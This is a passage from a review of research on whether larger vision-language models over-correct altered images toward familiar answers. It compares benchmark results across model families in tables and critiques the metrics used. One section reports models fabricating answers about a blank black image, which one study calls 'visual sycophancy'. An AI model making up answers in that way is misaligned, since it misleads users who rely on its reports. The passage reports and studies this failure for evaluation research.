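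Larger models do not generally ignore their prompts, since they repeat words from the prompt more readily when the words are random and have nothing to do with the question. This split may not hold for current models. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia date from 2023 and were not trained to follow instructions, and the largest of them is much smaller than the PaLM model that partly recovered on the prize tasks.

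### Transcribing text from images

The same problem arises when vision-language models transcribe, because they have to copy text from a picture. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested transcription on 175 scanned pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. If a system accepted free-form instructions, the prompt told it to preserve the original spelling.

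Several vision-language models nevertheless corrected misspelled words without marking the change, though they did so inconsistently. Qwen 3.6, in its reasoning mode, corrected "avejas" but not "permamentes". DocTR, a conventional text-recognition program, sometimes misread letters but did not appear to correct spelling.

Standard accuracy scores can hide this problem. Qwen's median character error rate was 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for DocTR, even though Qwen altered some of the source text. Gardella and colleagues give examples of corrected spellings but don't report how often they occurred. The pages are poor black-and-white scans of microfilm, so some of the corrections may have been reasonable guesses at letters that were hard to read.

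*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) avoided the second difficulty by using clean, legible pages made from web text, with about 5% of the characters altered. Some words had their inner letters scrambled, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". Others had letters replaced with similar-looking or random ones. The models were asked for all the text in the document but were not told to keep errors.

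In one test, Qwen3-VL-4B had to read a single highlighted word. It gave the original word for 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of those with similar-looking letters, but for none of the words with random letters. This suggests that the model relies on a prior for familiar words, because random letters leave no familiar word to restore. The model also restored 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, but none with eight or more.

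Lee and colleagues also tested 15 systems on whole pages and sorted their errors on altered words. For scrambled English words, none of the errors by the two conventional programs restored the original word. Among vision-language models, the share of errors that did so ranged from zero for Gemini 3 Flash to 58.63% for olmOCR-2, a model trained specifically for transcription. Because these are shares of errors rather than of all altered words, a model with a high share may still restore few words.

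No study appears to have tested transcription across a full range of model sizes in one family. The closest comparison is between the two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, which were among the 15 systems Lee and colleagues tested. Restored words made up 35.45% of the smaller model's errors on scrambled English words and 30.25% of the larger one's. Altered text also affected the larger model less overall in English and Chinese, but in Korean, two of the three kinds of alteration affected it more.

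## Do larger vision-language models of the same family over-correct more?

Published comparisons give conflicting results, sometimes for the same models. On VLMBias, the larger model gives the familiar wrong answer more often in two families, including Qwen2.5-VL, and less often in a third. On a newer test of unusual scenes, the largest model follows its prior less often than the smallest in all six families compared, again including Qwen2.5-VL.

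Larger models can also do worse on ordinary visual questions. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports such declines in four model families. A lower score alone therefore doesn't show that a prior caused the decline.

### The VLMBias comparisons

Vo and colleagues tested two sizes of Pixtral, from the French company Mistral, and two of Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL. The last column of the table is 100% minus the other two percentages.

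| Model | Correct | Familiar wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral, 12 billion | 12.2% | 59.0% | 28.9% |
| Pixtral, 124 billion | 13.6% | 72.3% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 16.6% | 52.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 13.9% | 67.9% | 18.2% |

The bias rate was 1.23 times as high in the larger Pixtral model and 1.29 times as high in the larger Qwen model. Vo and colleagues suggest that larger models have memorised more associations from their training data, and that these reinforce the familiar answer.

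Accuracy changed much less than the bias rate. Most of the extra familiar answers replaced other wrong answers, which could happen without any increase in over-correction. Suppose neither model can count the stripes on an altered American flag. The smaller one answers 11 or 16, while the larger one, which has learned the usual flag better, answers 13. The larger model then has a higher bias rate, even though it had no correct count to override.

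The flag results are harder to explain this way, because accuracy itself fell, from 18.5% to 7.7% in Pixtral and from 23.8% to 11.3% in Qwen2.5-VL. The larger models apparently got flags wrong that the smaller ones got right. But some of the smaller models' correct answers may have been lucky, since a slight miscount will sometimes give the right number.

Average accuracy also fell across the five subjects that alter a familiar thing (animals, logos, flags, chess pieces and game boards), from 6.2% to 5.0% in Pixtral and from 9.5% to 4.8% in Qwen2.5-VL. The larger Pixtral model has a slightly better overall score mainly because it scored 18.5% on the patterned grids, compared with 3.0% for the smaller one. Pixtral therefore improved most where it had no prior from training to override, as one would expect if larger models over-correct more. However, the larger Pixtral model also did better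 on logos, which doesn't fit this pattern. The animals provide no evidence either way, because all four models scored almost zero on them.

Molmo, a family trained to mark the objects it counts, shows the opposite trend. Its bias rate fell from 32.8% at 7 billion parameters to 23.9% at 72 billion. But the larger model's accuracy was 36.4%, compared with 38.4% for the smaller one, and it made more mistakes of other kinds.

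Vo and colleagues also found a higher average bias rate in the five closed models in their main test than in these four open ones (75.7% against 62.9%), which they attribute to the closed models' greater size and knowledge. This is weak evidence for an effect of size, because the developers have not published the closed models' sizes and the models differ in many other ways. The newer GPT-5 and Grok-4 had bias rates of 57.4% and 54.3%, lower than those of the larger Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models.

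*Bigger Is Not Better* (Grob, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, makes the broadest claim that larger models over-correct more. It reports that larger models relied more on language priors and less on visual evidence across six model families and three benchmarks of counterfactual images. If the trend is that general, the VLMBias results for Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL are part of a wider pattern. The abstract doesn't name the families or give the size of the effect, so the claim is hard to weigh against studies that publish a figure for each model.

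### Altered illusions in VI-Probe

VI-Probe, the illusion test by Sun and colleagues, has the best controls of any of these comparisons. It covers 27 classic illusions of size and length, brightness and colour, and orientation. Its 870 original figures vary in details that don't affect the illusion, such as the colour of the circles in the Ebbinghaus figure. Each original also has versions altered at ten strengths so that the textbook answer is false. Every figure has a control version without the misleading surroundings.

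The models answered two opposite forms of each question, such as "Are the two targets the same?" and "Are the two targets different?" An item counted as correct only if both answers were right, so a model that always says yes scores zero.

To separate the effect of a famous illusion from ordinary trouble with altered figures, Sun and colleagues calculated what they call the illusion multiplier:

R = |drop in accuracy on illusions| ÷ |drop in accuracy on controls|

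Each drop is accuracy on the original figures minus accuracy on the altered ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87.3 points on the illusions and 44.3 points on the controls, so its R is 1.97. The researchers interpret an R well above 1 as a sign that memory overrides the picture, and an R well below 1 as a sign of weak vision. The table lists each family's models from smallest to largest, or from the cheapest tier to the most expensive where sizes are secret.

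| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 46% | 47% | 56% | 66% | 0.12 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 87% | 9% | 93% | 30% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% | 1.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 26% | 89% | 45% | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% | 1.01 |
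| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 52% | 42% | 82% | 47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 21% | 92% | 50% | 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 22% | 14% | 74% | 11% | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 55% | 18% | 84% | 21% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 61% | 24% | 88% | 19% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 65% | 18% | 92% | 24% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 63% | 33% | 94% | 29% | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 78% | 16% | 89% | 24% | 0.96 |
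| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion (22 billion active) | 71% | 23% | 89% | 30% | 0.81 |

In every family, the smallest or cheapest model has the lowest R. Among the closed models, GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about as well on altered illusions as on the originals, while the more expensive models from the same companies did far worse on the altered ones.

Haiku was right on 51% of the altered illusions, compared with 26% for Sonnet and 28% for Opus. Haiku also scored highest on the altered controls, so part of its lead comes from better performance on altered figures in general. Anthropic has not published the sizes of the three models, so this comparison is between product tiers rather than parameter counts. Opus 4.1 is also an earlier version than the other two.

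The multiplier ignores the sign of each change, even though both Haiku and GPT-5-Nano were slightly more accurate on altered illusions than on the originals. It also rises whenever a model learns the textbook answers, even if its performance on altered figures stays the same. This explains most of the increase in Qwen2.5-VL. From 3 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 22% to 65% on the original illusions but only from 14% to 18% on the altered ones, which widened the conflict gap from 8 to 47 points.

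The smallest Qwen2.5-VL model also had trouble with the questions. In a related test, it gave the same yes-or-no answer to two opposite questions 47% of the time across all image types. Its low scores are therefore partly due to poor language understanding, and a comparison that starts from this model will exaggerate any change with size.

A simpler measure is how many points a model loses on altered figures when the misleading surroundings are present. For the OpenAI models, this loss rises from 19 points for Nano to 21 for Mini and 48 for GPT-5. It rises from 11 to 19 to 22 points across Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and from 5 to 29 across the two Gemini models. For Qwen2.5-VL it never exceeds 6 points, and two of the four models did slightly better with the surroundings. The Qwen2.5-VL models also failed on the plain figures, so most of their errors on altered illusions look like weak vision.

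Qwen3-VL provides the best evidence from models of known size. Between 8 and 32 billion parameters, accuracy on altered illusions fell from 33% to 16%, while accuracy on altered controls fell only from 29% to 24%. The 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model scored 23% on altered illusions, higher than the 32-billion-parameter model. Its active size is between those of the other two models, so when the three are ranked by active size, accuracy on altered illusions falls and R rises at each step. Three models are too few to show that active size is the right way to rank them.

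Sun and colleagues used the ten strengths to test whether making the change more obvious improves the models' accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy on the altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5% at every strength. Claude Opus 4.1's rose from 22% to 40%, so it was responding at least partly to the change. Many models kept giving the original answer well past the strength at which people notice the change about 95% of the time. These curves are hard to interpret, though, because GPT-5's accuracy on the plain control figures fell from 70% to 25% as the change grew, even though a bigger difference should be easier to see.

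The researchers also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the two parts carefully. On the size illusions, this instruction raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered figures by 64 points but cut its accuracy on the originals by 84. Sun and colleagues conclude that the instruction suppresses memory and reveals an ability to see. But much of the effect could come from GPT-5 switching its default answer, since a model that began calling nearly every pair different would also gain on the altered figures and lose on the originals. Three of the four Qwen2.5-VL models, those with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, improved on both kinds of figure, which fits the view that they have weaker memories of the illusions.

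Drawing alignment marks and measuring grids over the figures raised accuracy on the originals for 13 of the 15 models and lowered it on the altered figures for 12. Sun and colleagues think the marks made the figures look more like the familiar versions.

They conclude that reliance on memory grows with capability, though they add that architecture or training may matter more than the number of parameters. The results for the closed models support the link with capability, at least for this kind of picture. We can't tell from those results how much size contributes, because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models are.

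### Making up answers to a blank image

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) took 1,000 questions about photographs, replaced each photograph with a black frame, and checked whether the model refused to answer or made something up. They also measured how much the black frame changed the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers.

Two of their categories matter for the question of size. In a language shortcut, the model detects that the image is missing, but its answer probabilities hardly change. In what they call visual sycophancy, the model also detects the missing image and its probabilities do change, yet it still gives a made-up answer. The name is slightly misleading because no user pressures the model.

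Between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the rate of language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while the rate of visual sycophancy rose from 25.5% to 40.1%. Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision also showed more visual sycophancy at 90 billion parameters (48.0%) than at 11 billion (34.3%). Hong and Quan conclude that larger models of the same generation fabricate answers more often.

That is clearly true of Llama. Its total share of made-up answers rose from 45.8% to 76.4%, and its refusals fell from 44.5% to 16.9%. For Qwen2.5-VL, however, the total share of made-up answers was slightly lower in the larger model, at 40.4% compared with 45.8%, and refusals were more common. When the larger model made up an answer, the missing image had nearly always changed its probabilities. The same was true of only a little over half of the smaller model's made-up answers.

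The newer Qwen3-VL models rarely made anything up. The rate was 4.7% at 8 billion parameters and 1.1% at 32 billion. Hong and Quan suspect that Alibaba changed the later stages of training, although they can't separate this from other differences between the generations.

These figures come from Hong and Quan's corrected version of the paper. Earlier versions counted many explicit refusals as visual sycophancy and reported a rise from 72.4% to 95.3% in Qwen2.5-VL. The two largest models ran in a compressed 4-bit form and the smaller ones did not, so the models in each pair differed in more than size.

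A made-up answer about a black frame shows that a model will fall back on what is typical when it has no evidence. That weakness is related to over-correction but different, because a black frame doesn't contradict anything. In a condition closer to over-correction, Hong and Quan showed models an unrelated photograph containing none of the objects in the question. Qwen2.5-VL answered as if the objects were there in 15.1% of cases at 7 billion parameters and 9.7% at 72 billion. In Qwen3-VL, the rate rose with size from 12.2% to 14.3%. Neither change is large, and they go in opposite directions.

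### Unusual scenes and each model's own prior

*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence that larger models over-correct less. It is a different paper from the illusion benchmark *Seeing Is Believing?* Its test, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about rare but possible scenes. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114, and the question asks what he wrote. Most leading models answered 114.

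Each model first answers every question without the picture, and that answer serves as its prior. The researchers drop the questions the model gets right without the picture. The prior adherence rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model repeats its answer when given the picture. VLMBias instead sets one familiar answer to each question in advance and uses it for every model.

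| Family | Sizes, in billions | Prior adherence rate | Accuracy, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 2, 8, 14, 38 | 51.5%, 47.2%, 38.6%, 30.0% | 42.9% to 63.0% |
| InternVL3 | 2, 14, 38, 78 | 62.8%, 48.4%, 36.8%, 37.0% | 30.7% to 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3, 7, 32, 72 | 63.2%, 55.4%, 42.8%, 37.0% | 28.8% to 54.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2, 4, 8 | 59.4%, 51.1%, 42.7% | 33.9% to 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2, 9, 27 | 55.6%, 51.2%, 39.3% | 34.2% to 54.9% |
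| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5, 7, 72 | 72.1%, 67.1%, 59.5% | 21.5% to 32.0% |

The rate fell by at least 12 points from the smallest to the largest model in every family. It fell at every step up in size except from 38 to 78 billion parameters in InternVL3, where it stayed at about 37%. Accuracy also rose, so the larger models were replacing answers from their priors with correct ones rather than with new mistakes. Three closed models roughly matched or slightly beat the best open one, with rates from 26% for GPT-5.5 to 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

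Ma and colleagues nonetheless conclude that prior adherence does not improve with scale. That is hard to reconcile with their overall results, but they base it on two narrower findings. The first is that larger models had no consistent advantage in certain categories of question. The second comes from measuring how much the picture raised a model's log-odds for the correct answer. In larger models, the picture made a big difference on more questions, but the number on which it made little difference did not fall correspondingly, and in some families it rose.

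Both patterns can hold at once. A larger model may follow the picture on more questions overall and still rely on a few strong priors as much as a small model does, or more. A benchmark made up mostly of very famous facts, such as the number of stripes on an Adidas shoe, would then make large models look worse than one with a broader mix of expectations.

The falling rates don't prove that larger models give their priors less weight, either. ViSiP-Bench doesn't control for whether a model can read the unusual detail, so better vision alone could lower the prior adherence rate as models grow.

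The studies' results differ even within one family, Qwen2.5-VL. From the 7-billion-parameter model to the 72-billion-parameter model, the prior adherence rate on ViSiP-Bench fell from 55% to 37%, while the bias rate on VLMBias rose from 53% to 68%. On the altered illusions in VI-Probe, both models had an accuracy of 18%.

### Blue bananas and reversed sizes

Larger models also tend to favour the picture when the altered property is colour. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) used 493 pictures of everyday things in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and compared the model's final scores for the pictured colour and the usual colour in each case. The table shows how often the pictured colour scored higher.

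| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 (8 and 26 billion) | 58% | 87% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 and 72 billion) | 75% | 96% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 (7 and 13 billion) | 91% | 91% |

The usual colour therefore scored higher in 42% of cases for the smaller InternVL2 model and 13% for the larger one. The gap between the two scores was also wider in the larger models. LLaVA-v1.5 did not improve with size, but its smaller model was already at 91% and its two models are close in size.

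This measure compares only two words, and a model can give "blue" a higher probability than "yellow" when it is unlikely to output either. This is a concern for the smaller InternVL2 model, because the correct colour ranked far down its list of possible next tokens and led the usual colour by only a small margin. The rise from 58% to 87% shows a change in which of the two colours the model ranks higher, but its written answers might not have changed by as much.

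The improvement did not carry over to questions about object size. The same researchers used 727 pictures in which the usual size relationship between two things was reversed and asked which was bigger. The smaller InternVL2 model agreed with the picture 76% of the time, and the larger one 74%. For LLaVA-v1.5, agreement rose from 75% in the smaller model to 81% in the larger one. These figures are less reliable than those for colour, because agreement fell to between 48% and 54% when the researchers asked which thing was smaller. This suggests that the models were partly responding to the word "bigger" rather than comparing the objects.

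Colour may be an easy case. A blue banana is blue over much of the picture, but a fifth leg or a fourteenth stripe is a small part of it, and the model has to count to notice it. The colour results show that larger models don't always follow their priors when the image conflicts with them. This is compatible with the flag results on VLMBias, which involve a harder visual task and different facts.

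### When the user asks for the usual answer

Sometimes the user wants the model to answer from its prior. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, gave models pictures of recoloured objects from the same collection and asked two kinds of question. One kind was about the picture, such as "What color is this strawberry here?", and the other was about the world, such as "What color is a strawberry usually?" For a blue strawberry, the right answers are blue and red, respectively.

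All five models were at least 86% accurate when the question was about the picture. When it was about the world, they were right at least 91% of the time with a normally coloured picture, but with a recoloured one they often gave the colour shown.

| Model | Usual colour, normal picture | Usual colour, recoloured picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 95.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 95.7% | 55.7% |
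| PaliGemma, 3 billion | 91.7% | 32.4% |
| PaliGemma, 10 billion | 93.0% | 44.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 94.7% | 21.7% |

The mistake here is the reverse of over-correction, since the model follows the picture when it should use its memory. In both families with two sizes, Qwen2.5-VL and Google's PaliGemma, the larger model made this mistake less often. LLaVA-NeXT, at 7 billion parameters, did much worse than the Qwen model of the same size, so parameter count isn't the only factor.

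The improvement has two possible explanations. Larger models may have stronger priors, which would help them here but hurt them on a picture of a five-legged dog. Or they may be better at working out which source the question calls for, which would help them in both cases.

The answers to the questions about the picture favour the second explanation. If the larger models simply had stronger priors, those priors should also have distorted their answers about the strawberry in the picture, but models of both sizes usually reported the altered colour. This is only weak evidence, because the pictures were clear and the word "here" referred directly to them. A stronger prior might override a barely noticeable extra stripe but not an obvious patch of blue.

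The test also doesn't show how well the smaller models had learned the usual colours. They could have scored well on normal pictures by reporting the colour of the strawberry shown, which was the usual one. Asking for the usual colour without a picture would separate models that can't give it from models that can but are misled by the picture. Both of the larger models have 10 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not extend to the sizes at which VLMBias found higher bias rates.

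### An older finding about illusions

*Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models were more susceptible to visual illusions, which can sound like early evidence of over-correction. The researchers built a set of 100 images in which two things are identical but look different to people. They tested four model families, including OFA and Unified-IO, which each came in four sizes. In one task, the model had to locate an object from a description that makes sense only to someone who experiences the illusion, such as "the smaller ball" when both balls are the same size.

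Larger models gave humanlike answers more often. In OFA and Unified-IO, the correlation between model size and the rate of these answers was between 0.69 and 0.98 across four tasks. With only four sizes in each family, three of the eight correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level. Many models also failed to recognise that the two things being compared were identical even without the illusion, and the researchers excluded those cases.

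A humanlike answer in the 2023 test is close to the opposite of over-correction. A model that recalls the textbook explanation would say that the two things are equal, so stronger memories of famous illusions would make it look less human. The test also used only genuine illusions, so it could not show whether a model repeats the textbook answer when that answer is no longer true.

### The results by family

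The table covers only tests in which following the prior was a mistake, and leaves out the usual-colour questions and the 2023 study. "More" means the larger model relied more on its prior by the measure shown. The table includes the black-frame results for comparison, although no picture in that test contradicted the prior.

| Family | Sizes compared | Measure | Smaller to larger | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
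| Pixtral | 12 and 124 billion | Bias rate, VLMBias | 59% to 72% | More |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 and 72 billion | Bias rate, VLMBias | 53% to 68% | More |
| Molmo | 7 and 72 billion | Bias rate, VLMBias | 33% to 24% | Less |
| Six families in *Bigger Is Not Better* | Several per family | Reliance on priors, three benchmarks | Trend only | More |
| GPT-5 | Nano and full model, sizes secret | Illusion multiplier, VI-Probe | 0.12 to 1.97 | More |
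| Claude | Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1, sizes secret | Illusion multiplier, VI-Probe | 0.23 to 1.01 | More |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite and Flash, sizes secret | Illusion multiplier, VI-Probe | 0.28 to 1.30 | More |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 and 72 billion | Accuracy on altered illusions, VI-Probe | 18% to 18% | No change |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 and 32 billion | Accuracy on altered illusions, VI-Probe | 33% to 16% | More |
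| InternVL3.5 | 2 to 38 billion | Prior adherence, ViSiP-Bench | 52% to 30% | Less |
| InternVL3 | 2 to 78 billion | Prior adherence, ViSiP-Bench | 63% to 37% | Less |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 to 72 billion | Prior adherence, ViSiP-Bench | 63% to 37% | Less |
| Qwen3-VL | 2 to 8 billion | Prior adherence, ViSiP-Bench | 59% to 43% | Less |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 to 27 billion | Prior adherence, ViSiP-Bench | 56% to 39% | Less |
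| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5 to 72 billion | Prior adherence, ViSiP-Bench | 72% to 60% | Less |
| InternVL2 | 8 and 26 billion | Usual colour scores higher | 42% to 13% | Less |
| InternVL2 | 8 and 26 billion | Usual size relationship scores higher | 24% to 26% | Little change |
| Qwen2-VL | 7 and 72 billion | Usual colour scores higher | 25% to 4% | Less |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 7 and 13 billion | Usual colour scores higher | 9% to 9% | No change |
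| Llama-3.2-Vision | 11 and 90 billion | Made-up answers to a black frame | 46% to 76% | More |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 and 72 billion | Made-up answers to a black frame | 46% to 40% | Less |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 and 32 billion | Made-up answers to a black frame | 5% to 1% | Less |

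## Why do the size comparisons disagree?

Larger models usually recognise more subjects and see more detail than smaller ones, and they may also differ in how much they rely on their priors. A test that doesn't separate these differences can make over-correction appear to rise with size when it is falling, or the reverse.

### How a small model can look unbiased

Suppose a test shows 100 altered pictures to two models from one family. The small model recognises 50 of the subjects and gives the familiar answer for 40 of them. It has no familiar answer for the other 50. The large model recognises all 100 subjects and gives the familiar answer for 60. The bias rate across all pictures rises with size from 40% to 60%, but the rate among recognised subjects falls from 80% to 60%.

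Weak vision can have the opposite effect. Suppose both models recognise every subject but give the familiar answer whenever they can't make out the altered part. Out of 100 pictures, the small model can make out the altered part in 50 and over-corrects in 10 of those, so it gives 60 familiar answers. The large model can make it out in 90 and over-corrects in 36 of those, so it gives 46. The bias rate falls with size from 60% to 46%, even though the rate of over-correction on readable pictures doubles from 20% to 40%.

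These effects could explain part of the disagreement over Qwen2.5-VL, whose larger version gave the familiar answer more often on VLMBias but followed its prior less often on ViSiP-Bench. Failing to recognise a flag lowers a model's bias rate on VLMBias, so that benchmark may understate how much small models rely on their priors. ViSiP-Bench may overstate it, because failing to read an unusual detail raises a model's prior adherence rate. Confirming this would require testing recognition and vision separately on the same pictures at each model size.

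*Mandela-Bench* contains a real example of the recognition problem. It took 132 famous images, replaced a public figure's face with an invented one, and asked models only whether each picture was real. A model that names the missing person and calls the picture real is relying on its memory of the original. *Mandela-Bench* also tested whether the models recognised a different set of 902 edited images. The table shows the results for the Qwen3.5 family.

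| Qwen3.5 model | Recognises the image | Names the missing person | Names the person and calls the picture real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 billion | 18.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 billion | 72.9% | 20.5% | 18.9% |
| 9 billion | 79.6% | 29.5% | 25.0% |
| 27 billion | 83.6% | 40.2% | 33.3% |
| 35 billion (3 billion active) | 86.3% | 44.7% | 33.3% |
| 122 billion (10 billion active) | 88.5% | 61.4% | 43.2% |

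The over-correction rate in the last column rises with model size, but the two smallest models could not make this mistake because they never named the missing person. When the 4-billion-parameter model named the person, it called the picture real in 25 of 27 cases (93%). The largest model did so in 57 of 81 cases (70%). Between these two models, the overall rate more than doubled, while the rate among answers that named the person fell. Some of that fall may reflect how the models explain their answers, since a model that detects the new face may name the missing person in its explanation.

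The smallest model's results also show why a test needs unaltered images. When asked whether images were real or fake, it called 80.7% of all the edited images fake, compared with 48.4% for the largest model. But it was right about only 24.7% of the unaltered images, so it was calling most images fake regardless of what they showed.

To test whether recognition itself causes models to miss edits, the researchers used forgeries in which the edit was away from the main figure. One places George Orwell, who died in 1950, among the photographers at the 1986 World Cup final. They cropped each picture to keep the inserted person but remove the famous scene, and added a caption giving the event and date. Compared with full images without captions, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on forged and untouched pictures) rose by 0.2 to 18.7 points in all 21 models that recognised at least half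 of the images and caught at least a tenth of the forgeries. In the 11 models that recognised fewer than half, the median change was 0.4 points.

The caption alone cannot explain the gain. When the researchers added the same caption to the full picture, none of the 21 models detected significantly more forgeries, and six detected significantly fewer.

A fair test must also establish that the model can see the alteration. For five models, the researchers showed the original and replacement faces on their own and asked whether each was the named person. Kimi-K3, a large open model from Moonshot AI, told them apart in 55 of 119 pairs, but still called the full edited picture authentic for 63.6% of those 55. This is good evidence of over-correction, because the model could distinguish the faces outside the famous scene. However, the five models aren't different sizes from the same family, so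 comparing them can't establish whether this kind of failure increases with size.

Smaller language backbones can also weaken vision directly. In *Downscaling Intelligence*, Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) built four vision-language models around Qwen3 language models with 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters, starting with the same vision encoder and using the same training data for all four. From the largest model to the smallest, performance fell by 48% at locating objects and by 38% on a test of visual similarity. Performance on most other tasks, including those that depend mainly on knowledge, fell only modestly.

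Endo and Yeung-Levy then separated seeing from reasoning by having one model describe the visual details relevant to a question and a text-only model answer from that description. Shrinking only the first model lowered average accuracy by 15 points on tasks like those in its training and by 7 points on an outside benchmark. A small model can therefore miss details that a larger one extracts with the same type of encoder. The study did not include altered pictures, but on those, more of a small model's familiar answers may come from missing the change.

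### Reversed arrows in software diagrams

The July 2026 UML study by Cheng and colleagues includes controls for reading the labels and for reading the arrows. The arrows represent inheritance (one class is a kind of another), aggregation and composition (two forms of whole and part), and dependency (one class relies on another). The study covers four sizes each of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL (called Qwen3 in the paper), plus OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

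The researchers made 6,000 ordinary diagrams with two classes and 6,000 matching ones with the arrow reversed, and showed each at three image sizes. The prompt explained the notation and told the models to use only the picture. The models could answer "True", "False" or "Unknown", and "Unknown" counted as wrong. The control diagrams had initial letters instead of class names.

| Model | Correct, reversed arrow | Correct, letters only |
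|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 21.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 32.2% | About 68% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 76.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 80.3% | 99.1% |
| InternVL3.5, 2 billion | 39.1% | 20.1% |
| InternVL3.5, 4 billion | 1.7% | 12.4% |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 15.0% | 49.2% |
| InternVL3.5, 38 billion | 18.8% | Just over 50% |

Most of the rise in Qwen3-VL's accuracy on reversed arrows, from 21.74% to 80.29%, comes from larger models being able to do the task at all, so it is not strong evidence that they over-correct less. The smallest model got less than 1% of the letter diagrams right, although always answering "True" would score about 50%, so it probably often answered "Unknown". The 4-billion-parameter model did well with letters on three relations but scored below 18% on dependency. Only the two largest models could read nearly all the arrows, and accuracy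 on reversed diagrams rose by just 4 points from the smaller of the two to the larger.

That small average gain hides a large decline on one relation. The table compares these two models at the smallest image size.

| Relation | Letters only, 8 to 32 billion | Reversed arrow, 8 to 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 99% to 99% | 63% to 84% |
| Composition | 96% to 99% | 84% to 97% |
| Dependency | 97% to 99% | 83% to 91% |
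| Inheritance | 99% to 99% | 77% to 50% |

On inheritance, both models read the arrows almost perfectly when the labels were letters, but the larger one did much worse when the names suggested the opposite answer. This is some of the clearest evidence that over-correction can increase with size, but the pattern reversed on the other three relations. The larger model may have a stronger prior about which things are kinds of other things, but the study did not measure how strong either model's priors were.

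InternVL3.5 appears to show inverse scaling, since its 2-billion-parameter model did better on reversed arrows than any larger version. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is an artefact, because the three smaller models fail the controls. The smallest often couldn't recover the letters, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models could read the letters but couldn't reliably read the arrows. The smallest model also did better on the reversed diagrams than on the letters, which suggests that it got the reversed diagrams right without reading the arrows.

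Their argument is convincing for the three smaller models. The 38-billion-parameter model passed the researchers' 50% threshold, but only when its scores were averaged across relations. At the smallest image size, it scored 99% on aggregation and 97% on composition with letters, but only 9% on dependency and 4% on inheritance, so its results on those last two are weak evidence about over-correction. On aggregation, however, it was right about 98% of ordinary diagrams and only 25% of reversed ones. This model clearly over-corrects, but no smaller InternVL3.5 model reads the same arrows well enough for a fair comparison.

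Across the eight open models, the conflict gap was about 33 points at all three image sizes, so low resolution probably did not cause the models' mistakes.

A harder version used three-class diagrams in which every relation ran against expectation. Qwen3-VL's 32-billion-parameter model fell from 80.29% on two reversed classes to 32.24% on three. The smaller models scored higher on the three-class diagrams, with 44.01% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.08% for the 2-billion-parameter model. The larger models may fall back on their priors when a diagram becomes more complicated. But the paper gives no separate results for three-class diagrams with letters, so some of the drop could come from difficulty following two arrows at once.

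The two GPT-5.4 models did much better. GPT-5.4 Mini scored 97.95% on ordinary diagrams and 87.95% on reversed ones, while GPT-5.4 scored 90.73% and 91.10%. GPT-5.4's conflict gap is therefore about zero, but partly because it did worse than Mini on the ordinary diagrams. GPT-5.4, the more expensive model, had a clearer advantage on the three-class test, where it scored 86.05% and Mini scored 65.41%. VI-Probe found the opposite pattern on its altered illusions, where GPT-5 did worse than its cheaper versions.

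### Questions that only the smaller model gets right

Larger models also lose accuracy on some questions with no obvious connection to priors. In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues published a comparison of 19 models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2. Each model answered 29,386 questions from eight ordinary benchmarks, with reasoning modes turned off.

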